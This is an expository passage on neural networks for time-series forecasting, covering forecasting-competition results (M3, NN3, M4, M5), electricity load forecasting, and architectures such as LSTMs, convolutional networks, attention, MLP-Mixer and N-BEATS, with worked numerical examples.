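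Rocha and colleagues discuss a study by Kang and others, who found that the predictions of networks with many inputs often drift towards a constant, rather than continuing in a straight line, as the inputs become less familiar. That constant is close to the best single prediction for the training data, which under squared error is the average. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference partly to layers that keep a network's internal signals bounded by rescaling them. They consider the drift more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to question a plausible average than an absurd number. A sales forecast that fell back to the old level would be hard to spot for the same reason.

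*Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* (2024) proves that some ReLU network approximates a function on a bounded region and has a maximum rate of change no greater than the function's. This limits how fast the network's error can grow outside the region. If the network and the function each change by at most 2 per unit of input, the error one unit beyond the edge is at most 4 more than at the edge. Like the theorems of 1989, this theorem guarantees only that such a network exists.

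The practical remedy is to have the network forecast changes instead of levels. If sales rise by 1 every month, the monthly change is always 1 and never leaves the training region. The forecaster adds the predicted change to the last value. Weigend and colleagues similarly gave their network percentage changes in exchange rates instead of prices.

Differencing does not help if the rule changes. If a competitor opens next door, the same past sales can lead to lower future sales than before. No function of the window fits both periods, however many units the network has, unless the inputs show whether the competitor is there. Forecasters can retrain on recent data or keep adjusting the weights, as Widrow and Hoff's predictor did, but the network then has few examples of the new conditions to learn from.

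## How neural networks did in forecasting competitions

Most business series are shorter and noisier than the chaotic series that earned neural networks their reputation as forecasters. Lapedes and Farber could generate as many noise-free points as they wanted. A company with five years of monthly sales has only 60 observations, five for each calendar month. Its sales also reflect chance events, such as a strike or one large order, that no function of past sales can predict.

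Under these conditions, flexibility is expensive. Widrow and Hoff's misadjustment formula, the number of weights divided by the number of examples, gives a rough idea of the cost. With 60 examples, a rule with three adjustable numbers has a mean squared error about 5% above the best its form allows, and a rule with 30 has about 50%. The larger rule is therefore worse unless its extra flexibility removes about 30% of the squared error. On chaotic data the gain was far larger than that, but on sales data it could easily be smaller. (The formula is for linear units, so it is only a guide for networks.)

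The best-known forecasting competitions on business series are the M competitions, named after the forecaster Spyros Makridakis, who has run them since 1982.

### The reviews of the 1990s

Two reviews in 1998 assessed how well neural networks forecast. In *Forecasting with Artificial Neural Networks*, Zhang, Patuwo and Hu judged the networks' performance satisfactory overall, but found the evidence inconclusive on whether and when networks beat classical methods. They also noted that researchers still chose the number of inputs and hidden units largely by trial and error.

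Adya and Collopy, in *How Effective Are Neural Networks at Forecasting and Prediction?*, examined 48 business studies from 1988 to 1994. They checked whether each study compared its network fairly with alternatives on new data and whether the network was competently built and trained. Only 11 studies passed both tests. Another 11 had sound comparisons and favourable results despite flaws in the network. The other 26 fell short, many because they did not properly test the network against simpler methods.

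Of the 22 studies that Adya and Collopy kept, 18 favoured neural networks. That figure overstates the case for networks, because 11 of the studies were kept only for their favourable results. Of the other 11, which met both of the review's criteria, seven favoured networks. This is encouraging, but the studies are too few to settle the matter.

### M3 and NN3

In *The M3-Competition*, Makridakis and Hibon (2000) reported the first large test. It had 3,003 series, mostly from business and economics. The International Institute of Forecasters classes 1,428 of them as monthly, 756 as quarterly and 645 as yearly. According to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition*, monthly series had at least 48 observations and yearly ones at least 14. Entrants forecast up to 18 months, eight quarters or six years ahead.

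The one neural entry, AutomatANN, automatically chose a feed-forward network for each series. Its average sMAPE was 14.1%, better than the 15.5% of Naive 2, which repeats the last value after adjusting for the season, but worse than much simpler methods. Theta, the best method, scored 13.0%. It amounts to simple exponential smoothing plus a steady drift of half the slope of the series' trend line. Exponential smoothing with a damped trend, which flattens out at longer horizons, scored 13.6%.

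The NN3 competition, held in 2007, invited neural-network researchers to improve on earlier results. Entrants had to forecast 18 months ahead for two sets of unidentified monthly series from the M3 data, one of 111 series and one of 11. *Advances in forecasting with neural networks* (Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos, 2011) reports that on the set of 111, no neural or other machine-learning entry beat Theta, which had an sMAPE of 14.89%. Only one beat damped-trend smoothing, which scored 15.90%. Four of the new neural entries beat AutomatANN, which scored 16.81%, slightly worse than simple exponential smoothing at 16.42%. Crone and colleagues still drew a favourable conclusion, because combinations of networks did well and a neural method came first on the short, seasonal series, which they considered the hardest.

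Combining forecasts from several networks helps because training from different random starting weights produces different results, and averaging cancels part of the difference. *MLP ensembles improve long term prediction accuracy over single networks* (2011) describes an award-winning entry that took the median forecast of 15 MLPs for every series.

The best neural entry used echo state networks, which are recurrent networks with fixed random internal connections and trainable output weights. In *Stepping forward through echoes of the past*, Ilies, Jaeger and colleagues recount how a university seminar first tried several other methods, including MLPs, and found none better than exponential smoothing. Echo state networks trained on single series did no better. The group then noticed that the series fell into six blocks covering roughly the same dates, and trained 500 networks to forecast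 all the series in a block together. On 12 held-out months, the average sMAPE was lower than that of damped-trend smoothing in all six blocks, for example 5.6% against 7.9% in one block and 17.5% against 18.9% in another.

### The 2018 comparison

Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) returned to the M3 data in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*. They had tried to replicate a paper that reported remarkably accurate stock forecasts, but its authors never answered their requests for information. Makridakis and colleagues complained that studies of machine learning typically used few series, forecast only one step ahead and omitted simple benchmarks.

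Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) compared eight statistical methods with ten machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series of 81 to 126 observations. They fitted a separate MLP to each series, with up to five past values as inputs and 2N + 1 hidden units for N inputs. With five inputs, the network has 11 hidden units and 78 weights and biases, but an 81-month series provides at most 76 windows for fitting them.

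Data preparation greatly affected the MLP's accuracy. Its sMAPE one month ahead was 9.15% on the original data and 8.16% after the seasonal pattern was removed. The network could hardly have learned that pattern by itself, because a five-month window does not reach back to the same month a year earlier. Forecasting changes instead of levels, the usual remedy for trends, raised the error to 11.87%. This differencing can amplify noise. If a series is a steady trend plus independent random errors, each monthly change contains two of those errors.

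Makridakis and colleagues combined transformation, seasonal adjustment and trend removal because that combination gave the MLP its lowest MASE on the test months themselves. That choice favoured the network, but its sMAPE one month ahead was still 8.39%, compared with 7.19% for ARIMA, a family of linear models that includes autoregression. Over all 18 months, the MLP's sMAPE averaged 12.29%, compared with 12.77% for Naive 2 and 10.89% for Theta.

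The MLP fitted the training data better than ARIMA but forecast worse, a pattern that overfitting produces. Makridakis and colleagues acknowledged that they had used no rule for stopping training early other than a maximum of 500 iterations.

### The defenders' replies

Defenders of networks blamed the way researchers used them, and made three main complaints.

The best argument in defense of neural networks is that single business series contain too little data to train them well. Makridakis and colleagues conceded in 2018 that much longer series might change the result. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares tested this in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) by training on growing portions of 90 long series. The machine-learning methods improved relative to the statistical ones as the data grew.

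Defenders of neural networks also objected that many comparisons left trend and seasonality in the data. Exponential smoothing has a built-in component for each, whereas a network has to learn them from a few years of examples. This explains some poor results, but not the one in 2018, when the network received seasonally adjusted data.

The remaining complaint was poor tuning. A reader commenting on *Statistical machine learning forecasting methods* (2018), on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, noted that the MLP software was a wrapper around a program apparently last updated in 1995, which did not support ReLU units. Makridakis and his co-authors later replied that mature packages for deep-learning forecasts did not exist when they did the work in early 2017. Both points are fair, but a forecaster in 2017 would have faced the same shortage of mature packages.

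### One network for many series

A local model learns from one series, and a global model learns from many at once. Suppose a network receives the last 12 values, has two hidden layers of 50 units and forecasts the next six values. It has

(12 × 50 + 50) + (50 × 50 + 50) + (50 × 6 + 6) = 3,506

weights and biases. A series of 60 observations provides 60 − 12 − 6 + 1 = 43 examples, or about one for every 82 weights, which is far too few to prevent overfitting.

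With 100,000 such series, the same network has 4.3 million training examples, or about 1,200 for every weight. Chance events in one series no longer determine the weights, because fitting them would raise the error on the others. The global network also has far fewer parameters than a set of separate models. Fitting an autoregression with 12 weights and a constant to each series would take 1.3 million parameters in all.

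Training one network on many series works only if the series have something in common. If the same window usually precedes a rise in one group of series and a fall in another, a network given only that window will forecast the average of the two. The series also need a common scale, or those measured in millions will dominate training.

*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared 61 methods on the 100,000 series of the 2018 M4 competition. The main score was the average of a method's sMAPE and MASE, each divided by Naive 2's score on the same measure. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, none of the six pure machine-learning methods beat Comb, the average of three kinds of exponential smoothing, and only one beat Naive 2. The organisers' benchmark MLP, a small network fitted to one series at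 a time, also lost to Naive 2.

The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a global network. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, gives the equations. For monthly data, each series has a level l and 12 seasonal factors s, which the method updates with every new observation:

l_t = αy_t/s_t + (1 − α)l_{t−1} and s_{t+12} = βy_t/l_t + (1 − β)s_t.

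The method divides each value in the window by the latest level and by the seasonal factor for its month, and takes the logarithm. The network receives these numbers, and the forecast for h months ahead is

ŷ_{t+h} = exp(network output for h) × l_t × s_{t+h}.

Ignoring seasons, the shop in the first section had a last level of 13, and its last two values were 12 and 14. The network's inputs would be log(12/13) = −0.080 and log(14/13) = 0.074. If it returned 0.05, the forecast would be 13 × e^0.05 ≈ 13.7. A chain with the same sales pattern at a thousand times the volume would have identical inputs and a forecast of about 13,700, so both series can train the same weights.

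Each monthly series has only 14 parameters of its own: α, β and the 12 starting seasonal factors. The network's tens of thousands of weights are learned from all the monthly series together. Back-propagation adjusts the parameters and the weights at the same time, so the seasonal adjustment is also fitted to improve the forecast. In earlier work on the monthly M3 data, Smyl had removed the seasonality beforehand and could not beat the classical methods.

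Smyl's method was almost 10% more accurate than Comb by sMAPE. The runner-up also learned across series, using boosted decision trees to weight several mostly statistical forecasts. The result was a success for global training but not for the MLP, since Smyl's network was an LSTM, a recurrent network with a controlled memory. He wrote that non-recurrent networks would have done noticeably worse. The feed-forward N-BEATS later did better than Smyl's method on the same data.

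Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) tested the global MLP directly in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*. They repeated the 2018 comparison on the same 1,045 series with four kinds of deep network, each trained on all the series together. The table gives the sMAPE of selected methods.

| Method | Trained on | 1 month ahead | 18 months ahead | Average of 18 months |
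|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive 2 | Each series | 10.65% | 16.56% | 12.71% |
| MLP of 2018 | Each series | 7.98% | 17.20% | 12.29% |
| Global feed-forward network | All series | 10.35% | 14.08% | 11.51% |
| Exponential smoothing, form chosen automatically | Each series | 8.24% | 15.63% | 11.17% |
| Median of exponential smoothing and ARIMA | Each series | 7.91% | 15.07% | 10.97% |
| Median of all four kinds of deep network | All series | 8.55% | 13.81% | 10.41% |

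The global feed-forward network was better than the local MLP on average, though still slightly behind exponential smoothing. The improvement can't be attributed to global training alone, because the newer network was also larger, better tuned and trained to forecast all 18 months at once. Makridakis and colleagues think this last difference explains why it was weak one month ahead and strong at 18. When they fitted an exponential-smoothing model both ways, fitting it to all 18 months also made early forecasts worse and late ones better.

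Training one model on many series does not by itself make its forecasts accurate. On all 3,003 M3 series, a single linear regression trained this way had an sMAPE of 16.99%, worse than Naive 2 at 15.46%, because one linear formula could not handle the different seasonal patterns. The feed-forward network scored 13.37%, close to Theta at 13.05%. After 512 hours of tuning, the network took 1,370 minutes to train and forecast on the 1,045 series, compared with 34 minutes for exponential smoothing.

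### M5

M5, held in 2020, used daily sales from Walmart. The data contained 30,490 series for individual products in individual stores, or 42,840 including totals for departments, stores and states (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). Entrants had more than five years of data, along with prices, holidays and the days on which customers could use food benefits. They forecast the next 28 days.

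Many products sell nothing on most days, so a measure based on absolute errors would reward forecasts near zero. The organisers instead used a version of MASE based on squared errors and weighted the series by their sales in dollars.

Of 5,507 teams, 415 beat the best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks, a form of exponential smoothing. The winner, a South Korean undergraduate, beat it by 22.4% by averaging gradient-boosted tree models. Each such model adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The next two teams used neural networks. The runner-up used N-BEATS to adjust forecasts from boosted trees and beat the benchmark by 21.3%, and the third-placed team averaged 43 LSTM networks and beat it by 20.2%.

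Essentially all of the top 50 methods were trained on many series at once. The benchmarks included one MLP trained on each series separately and another trained on all of them together. Exponential smoothing beat both, so pooling the data did not make a simple MLP competitive here either. The top teams also used better input features, validated their models carefully and averaged several of them.

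Entrants drew different lessons from these results. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023), whose team combined the two, reports that both overtook statistical methods. *Forecasting with trees* (2021) stresses that trees outperformed deep learning. The network in third place nearly matched the trees, but most of the leading teams chose trees, which are quicker to train and need less data preparation.

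The top 50 teams beat the benchmark by an average of 40% on Walmart's total sales, but by only about 3% on individual products. Sales of a single product in one store vary mostly by chance, which a more flexible function cannot predict.

### Electricity load forecasting

Electricity companies adopted MLPs in daily operations in the 1990s, when the networks still performed poorly on business series. A company must forecast hourly demand, or load, for the next day or so to decide which power stations to run. One year provides 8,760 hourly values, with strong daily and weekly cycles. Smyl names energy as a field where machine learning has succeeded because its series are often numerous, long and accompanied by explanatory variables.

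The most important of these variables is temperature, and its effect is not linear. Demand rises in cold weather because of heating and in hot weather because of air conditioning. Suppose the load at temperature T, in megawatts, is

1,000 + 20·max(0, 15 − T) + 30·max(0, T − 22).

Electricity demand is 1,200 at 5 °C, 1,000 at 18 °C and 1,240 at 30 °C. A single weight on temperature cannot produce this curve, but two ReLU units can. An engineer could also build the two bends into a regression by hand, but a network can learn them from the data, along with how they vary with the hour and the season.

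Alireza Khotanzad and colleagues developed the best-known system, ANNSTLF, and reported in 1998 that 35 utilities in the United States and Canada were using it. It combined two feed-forward networks, one forecasting the load and the other the change in load, and weighted each by its recent accuracy.

In *Neural Networks for Short-Term Load Forecasting* (2001), Hippert, Pedreira and Souza reviewed papers published between 1991 and 1999. They found that the tests were often unsystematic or poorly reported, and that many of the networks seemed too large for their data. This mismatch was worst for networks that forecast all 24 hours of a day at once. A network with 60 inputs, 24 hidden units and 24 outputs has 2,064 weights and biases, but a year of data gives it only 365 daily examples.

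Hippert and colleagues' criticism resembles Adya and Collopy's of business forecasting, but load forecasters had an additional test because utilities were acting on the forecasts every day. This daily use is good evidence that the networks were accurate enough to be useful. It is weaker evidence that they beat a well-designed regression with the same temperature data, a comparison that the reviewers found many papers had not made convincingly.

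## The limits of plain feed-forward networks and the architectures that answered them

Some of the most successful networks in the M competitions, including Smyl's in M4, were LSTMs rather than plain MLPs. Plain feed-forward networks have four limits that newer designs address. They cannot use anything before their input window, they learn separate weights for each position in it, they are hard to train with many sigmoid layers, and they apply the same weights to every input. Most of these designs came from research on speech, images and language, and forecasters adopted them later.

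### A fixed memory

A feed-forward network with a lookback window of L values gives the same forecast for any two histories that share their last L values. Suppose a series repeats the pattern 1, 0, 0, 0. With a window of two, the input (0, 0) comes before a 0 half the time and before a 1 the other half. The best forecast for that input under squared error is 0.5, however long the network trains. A window of three is enough to predict every value. If the 1 came every 100 steps, the network would need a window of 99.

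A recurrent network can forecast that longer series with two ReLU units. One receives the present value x_t and its own previous output:

h_t = max(0, h_{t−1} + 1 − 100x_t).

The hidden state h_t counts the steps since the last 1 and returns to zero when the next 1 arrives. The output unit computes max(0, h_t − 98), which is 1 after 99 zeros in a row and 0 at every other step.

In 1986, Michael Jordan described a network whose hidden units receive the network's own previous output. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) fed back the hidden units' outputs instead. At each step, a set of "context units" stores a copy of these outputs, which the hidden units receive along with the next input. Elman, who worked on language, objected that a window forces the designer to set the maximum pattern length in advance and to give every input the same length.

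To test the design, Elman trained a network with two hidden units on a stream of 3,000 bits, which it received one at a time. Every third bit was the XOR of the two before it, and the others were random. After 600 passes through the stream, the network's error was lower on every third bit, the only predictable ones. Its outputs showed that it forecast every bit as the XOR of the previous two. A feed-forward network with a two-bit window could apply the same rule, so the experiment showed that a recurrent network can learn what to remember, but not that it does better than a window.

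Longer memories were much harder to train. Back-propagation carries the error signal back through the loop, and each step multiplies it by the loop's weight and the slope of the activation function. If that product is 0.9, the signal falls to about 0.00003 of its original size after 100 steps. If it is 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) pointed out in *Long Short-Term Memory* that the slope of a sigmoid is at most 0.25, so the signal shrinks unless the weight is above 4. Very large weights do not help, because they push the unit's sum to where the sigmoid is almost flat.

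Their solution, the LSTM, keeps the product at exactly 1. Its memory cell has no activation function in the loop, and the loop's weight is fixed at 1:

s_t = s_{t−1} + i_t × g_t.

Here s_t is the stored value, g_t is the new information and i_t is the input gate, a trainable unit with an output between 0 and 1. When the gate is near 0, new inputs barely affect the cell, so a stored 0.8 can stay close to 0.8 for hundreds of steps. An output gate controls when the rest of the network receives the stored value. In 1999, researchers added a forget gate, which multiplies s_{t−1} and lets the cell discard old information.

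In *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, Hochreiter compares the LSTM with older training methods on sequences whose last symbol repeats the first. One older method never succeeded when the two symbols were ten steps apart, even after five million training sequences. The LSTM succeeded in every trial at a distance of 100, after about 5,000 sequences. On a harder task with a distance of about 1,000, it needed 49,000 sequences. Hochreiter designed these artificial tasks to require a long memory, so the results are little evidence of how the LSTM performs on series that don't.

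Hochreiter and Schmidhuber conceded that earlier recurrent methods had no clear practical advantage over feed-forward networks with time windows. Gers and Schmidhuber (2001), in *Applying LSTM to Time Series Predictable Through Time-Window Approaches*, then tested the LSTM on two series used in earlier neural forecasting work, the Mackey–Glass equation and the Santa Fe laser. The LSTM's superiority did not carry over to these series, and they suggested using it only when simpler approaches fail. Takens's theorem offers an explanation, since a longer memory adds nothing if a short window already determines the state of the system.

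### One pattern in many positions

In a fully connected layer, a unit has a separate weight for every position in the input. It therefore has to learn a pattern again wherever the pattern can occur. Elman illustrated this with two vectors:

0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0

A person recognizes the bottom row as the top row's pattern moved two places to the right, but the rows have only one active position in common. A threshold unit with weights of 1 on positions two to four, zero elsewhere and a bias of −2.5 fires on the top row, where its sum is 0.5, but not on the bottom row, where its sum is −1.5. A network that forecasts sales has the same difficulty if a promotion can begin in any week of the input window.

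The solution is to use the same small set of weights at every position. *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks* (Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues, 1989) describes such a network, built to tell the spoken consonants B, D and G apart. Its input was 15 frames of sound, ten milliseconds apart, with 16 numbers in each. Each unit in the first hidden layer covered three frames at a time, so it had 3 × 16 = 48 weights, and it slid along the 15 frames to 13 positions. The table shows how many weights, excluding biases, eight such units need to produce their 8 × 13 = 104 outputs.

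| First hidden layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three-frame windows, same weights at every position | 8 × 48 | 384 |
| Three-frame windows, separate weights at each position | 8 × 13 × 48 | 4,992 |
| Every output connected to all 15 frames | 104 × 240 | 24,960 |

Weight sharing and short windows together reduce the number of weights by 98.5%. That matters because Waibel and colleagues had only about 800 training examples. During training, they calculated a weight change for each position and applied the average to the shared weights.

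The network correctly identified 98.5% of 1,946 test sounds from three speakers, compared with 93.7% for the best hidden Markov model tested, a standard speech-recognition method of the time. This supports the network's design as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of weight sharing, because a hidden Markov model is a different kind of model. Wan's network for the Santa Fe laser also shared weights, since each of its connections applied the same filter at every time step.

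Convolutional networks share weights across the two dimensions of an image. A 5 × 5 filter has 25 weights and fits into a 28 × 28 image in 24 × 24 = 576 positions. A fully connected layer with 576 outputs would need 576 × 784 = 451,584 weights. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a network with a highly constrained architecture to read digits from US zip codes. Its error rate was 1% when it could reject about 9% of the digits as too uncertain. They tried to leave as few weights as possible to be learned without weakening the network too much. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) described a system that was reading several million bank checks a day.

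A convolutional network still has a fixed memory, but adding layers lengthens it. In the network of Waibel and colleagues, each unit in the second hidden layer covers five neighbouring positions in the first, which together span seven frames of sound.

### Gradients through many layers

Telgarsky's folding network showed that depth can save a great many units, but training a deep network of sigmoid units is slow. As in the recurrent case, the error signal shrinks on its way back, here once for every layer instead of every time step. Take a chain of ten sigmoid units, each feeding the next with a weight of 1. The signal loses at least three quarters of its size at every unit, and after ten units at most

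0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

of it remains, or about one part in a million. The weights near the output change at a normal speed while those near the input hardly move. A higher learning rate does not solve the problem, because it speeds up both by the same factor. Wider layers give the signal more paths, but Hochreiter notes that the contributions of different paths can have opposite signs and cancel.

The ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 for positive sums, so active units do not weaken the signal. The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima used it in 1969, and in 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio found that it worked better than the activation functions then in common use. Its slope is zero for negative sums, however, so a unit whose sum is negative for every training example receives no signal and stops learning.

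By 2014, researchers could train networks of 20 to 30 layers, but adding more layers made accuracy fall sharply, even on the training data. Overfitting cannot explain this, because an overfitted network fits its training data well. A lack of approximation power cannot explain it either, because a deeper network could match a shallower one by copying its layers and passing the result through the extra ones unchanged. Training did not find weights that did even this well.

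Residual connections, introduced in 2015, made that solution easy to reach. A residual layer adds its input to its output:

y = x + F(x),

where F is one or more ordinary layers. If the weights in F are zero, the signal passes through unchanged. The slope of the layer is 1 + F′, where F′ is the slope of F. Suppose F′ is 0.1 in each of ten layers. Without the residual connections, the error signal would shrink to 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth. With them it becomes 1.1¹⁰, about 2.6 times its original size. The LSTM's memory cell uses the same addition across time, since it adds new information to the old value instead of replacing it.

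### Weights that depend on the input

Once trained, a layer h = f(Wx + b) uses the same matrix W for every input. Activation functions can switch units on and off, but the layer cannot give one input value more weight because of another. Suppose a shop estimates today's sales from three earlier days, one of which had a promotion. If today also has a promotion, the earlier promotion day is the best guide, but it may be any of the three.

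Attention calculates the weights from the data. Each earlier day has a key, which describes it, and a value, which is the information it can contribute. Today has a query. The network multiplies the query by each key to get a score and converts the scores s_j into positive weights that add up to 1:

a_j = e^{s_j} / Σ_k e^{s_k}.

The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In the example, the key is (1, 0) for an ordinary day and (0, 1) for a promotion day, and the values are sales of 10, 16 and 11, with the promotion on the second day. If today has a promotion, its query is (0, 4).

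| Today | Scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion, query (0, 4) | 0, 4, 0 | 0.018, 0.965, 0.018 | 15.8 |
| Ordinary, query (4, 0) | 4, 0, 4 | 0.495, 0.009, 0.495 | 10.5 |

If the promotion had been on the first day, with sales of 16, 10 and 11, the output for a promotion today would still be 15.8, because the large weight would move to the first day. In a trained network the queries, keys and values are weighted sums of the inputs, so training determines what counts as similar. McNames's winning entry in the Leuven contest also looked up similar past cases, but attention makes the lookup trainable.

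Attention first became important in translation. Recurrent translation models of 2014 compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it. Attention allowed the model to go back to every word of the original and weigh it at each step of the translation. The transformer of 2017 dropped recurrence, so it can process all positions in parallel, whereas a recurrent network has to take them in order.

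Attention compares each position with every other, so doubling the length of the input quadruples the number of comparisons. It also does not use the order of the inputs, which is why moving the promotion to another day in the example did not change the result. Designers therefore add information about position to the inputs.

### Feed-forward layers inside transformers

Transformers still use MLPs. Each block of a standard transformer has an attention layer followed by an MLP with one hidden layer, which processes every position separately using the same weights. Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP then transforms the information at each position.

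The MLP also holds about two thirds of the block's weights. Suppose each position is a list of d numbers. Attention needs four d × d matrices, one each for the queries, keys and values, and one to combine the results, so it has 4d² weights. In the standard design the MLP's hidden layer has 4d units. Its two matrices have d × 4d and 4d × d entries, or 8d² weights together. The MLP's share is

8d² / (4d² + 8d²) = 2/3.

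With d = 512, attention has 1,048,576 weights and the MLP has 2,097,152. Biases and other small parts barely change this ratio, but the hidden width does, and with 2d hidden units the MLP would have half of the combined weights.

### What approximation power does not settle

Most of these designs are universal approximators too. A recurrent network whose loop weights are all zero is an MLP, and so is a convolutional network whose filters cover the whole input. Transformers have their own approximation theorems. The 1989 theorems therefore give no reason to prefer either an MLP or one of these other designs.

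They can even be misleading. The fully connected version of the speech network could represent everything the shared version could, because its 24,960 weights could include 13 copies of the same 384 and zeros elsewhere. It could also represent much more, which is a disadvantage with 800 examples. It would have to learn from the data that a consonant sounds the same a few hundredths of a second later, whereas the shared network has this built in. Each design assumes something about the data, and the assumption helps only where it is roughly true.

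| Design | What it assumes | Where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| MLP on a window | Each position has its own meaning, and earlier values add nothing | Promotions that can fall on any day |
| Recurrent network | A fixed set of numbers, updated by one rule, can summarise the past | A rule that changes without warning |
| Convolutional network | Neighbouring values belong together, and a pattern means the same everywhere | A peak that is normal in December but alarming in June |
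| Attention | Comparing contents reveals which positions matter | Short, noisy series in which similarities arise by chance |

Approximation power is not enough if a network is hard to train. The deep networks of 2014 had enough of it but still fitted their training data worse than shallower ones. The amount of data also matters, because given many examples, a flexible network can learn what another design has built in.

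### MLP-Mixer

In *MLP-Mixer*, Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) tested how far data can replace built-in assumptions. Their network classifies images using only MLPs, without convolution or attention. It cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 × 16 and turns each patch into a list of numbers (768 in one of the medium-sized versions). This gives a table with a row for each patch and a column for each feature.

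Each layer of Mixer applies two MLPs to this table. The token-mixing MLP takes one column at a time, so it combines information from different places in the image. The channel-mixing MLP takes one row at a time and combines the features of a single patch. Both have residual connections. A Mixer layer is essentially a transformer block with an MLP in place of attention.

Mixer still shares weights heavily, since the same token-mixing MLP serves every column and the same channel-mixing MLP serves every row. In the version with 768 features, the hidden layers have 384 and 3,072 units, so one Mixer layer has

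2 × 196 × 384 + 2 × 768 × 3,072 ≈ 4.9 million

weights. A single fully connected layer from the whole table to another of the same size would have 150,528² weights, or about 22.7 billion. Mixer therefore has far fewer built-in assumptions than a convolutional network, but it is a long way from a plain MLP.

The table shows the percentage of ImageNet test images that each kind of network assigned to the correct one of 1,000 categories. The rows differ in the number of images used for the main training, and some of the networks also differ in size and image resolution.

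| Training images | Mixer | Vision transformer | Best convolutional network compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 76.4% | 79.7% | 86.5% |
| 14 million | 84.2% | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| 300 million | 87.9% | 88.6% | 89.2% |

With 1.3 million images, Mixer was ten points behind the best convolutional network, and a larger Mixer did worse, at 71.8%. Mixer fit the training data about as well as the vision transformer did, so the problem was overfitting. With 300 million images, Mixer was only 1.3 points behind the best convolutional network. Tolstikhin and colleagues also trained several models on portions of the largest dataset for the same number of steps. On 3% of the images, every Mixer overfitted strongly, and the convolutional network overfitted less. As the data increased, a large Mixer kept improving after the convolutional network had levelled off.

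In another experiment, Tolstikhin and colleagues tested the networks' built-in assumptions by rearranging the patches of every image, and the pixels within each patch, in the same way throughout training and testing. Mixer's accuracy did not change, because its layers treat no patch as the neighbour of any other, but a convolutional network's accuracy dropped sharply. When they scrambled the pixels across the whole image, Mixer lost about 45% of its accuracy and the convolutional network about 75%. Mixer's loss came from its one assumption about location, that the pixels in a patch belong together.

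Other groups reached similar designs within days. One of these designs, ResMLP, reduced the token-mixing MLP to a single fully connected layer, according to the survey *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?* (2021). Forecasters soon adapted the idea, using time steps instead of patches.

The image results do not automatically transfer to forecasting, for two reasons. First, a network trained on a company's 60 monthly observations has too few examples to do without built-in assumptions, and even the 100,000 series of M4 are far fewer than 300 million images. Second, a network trained on many images can learn rules that hold for images in general, such as that a cat remains a cat when it moves to another part of the picture. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that time series have no such common rules. For example, multiplying every value by a constant preserves the pattern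 of financial returns but can make a healthy heart recording look diseased.

Dai and colleagues take the argument as far as rejecting any universal forecasting model. But they accept that related series, such as electricity load and road traffic, share daily and weekly cycles, and support training large models within such groups.

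## How multilayer forecasting models since 2019 work

The multilayer models that returned to forecasting around 2019 are still feed-forward networks that take a window of L past values as input. They differ from earlier networks in how their layers connect, how they prepare the window and how they produce the forecast.

The last layer of all these models outputs all H steps of the horizon at once, so the network never receives its own forecasts as inputs. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, note that such direct forecasts do better than iterated ones when the horizon is long or a good one-step model is hard to get. Lapedes and Farber's direct method needed a separate network for each horizon, whereas a single network with H outputs uses the same hidden layers for all of them.

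### N-BEATS

Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, built a very deep network from blocks of fully connected layers. A block has four layers of ReLU units, followed by two linear maps that produce two short lists of coefficients, θᵇ and θᶠ. The block then computes

x̂ = Vᵇθᵇ and ŷ = Vᶠθᶠ.

The first output, x̂, called the backcast, has L numbers and reconstructs the block's input. The second, ŷ, has H numbers and is a partial forecast. Each column of Vᶠ is a curve over the horizon, and the coefficients determine how much of each curve goes into the forecast. In the generic version, the model also learns the curves during training.

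Each block subtracts its backcast from its input and passes on the remainder, and the network adds up the partial forecasts:

x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ − x̂_ℓ and ŷ = ŷ₁ + ŷ₂ + ŷ₃ + …

Suppose the input is months 3 to 6 of the shop's sales from the first section, and the first block has learned to find the trend and the second to find what alternates from month to month.

| | Window (4 months) | Next 2 months |
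|---|---|---|
| Input to block 1 | 11, 13, 12, 14 | |
| Output of block 1 | 11.75, 12.25, 12.75, 13.25 | 13.75, 14.25 |
| Input to block 2 | −0.75, 0.75, −0.75, 0.75 | |
| Output of block 2 | −0.75, 0.75, −0.75, 0.75 | −0.75, 0.75 |
| Remainder and total forecast | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 13, 15 |

The second block's task is easier because the trend is gone. Real backcasts need not be this exact, since training minimises only the forecast errors. A block can remove whatever would make forecasting harder for later blocks.

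The subtraction and the running sum of forecasts are both residual connections. Oreshkin and colleagues tested both by removing them from networks with the same number of layers. The table gives the main score of the M4 competition, on which Naive 2 scores 1. Each row is for an ensemble of 18 generic networks.

| Version | M4 score |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of connection | 0.803 |
| Subtraction, but only the last block forecasts | 0.811 |
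| Every block forecasts from the original window | 0.822 |
| Neither (a plain, very deep feed-forward network) | 1.030 |

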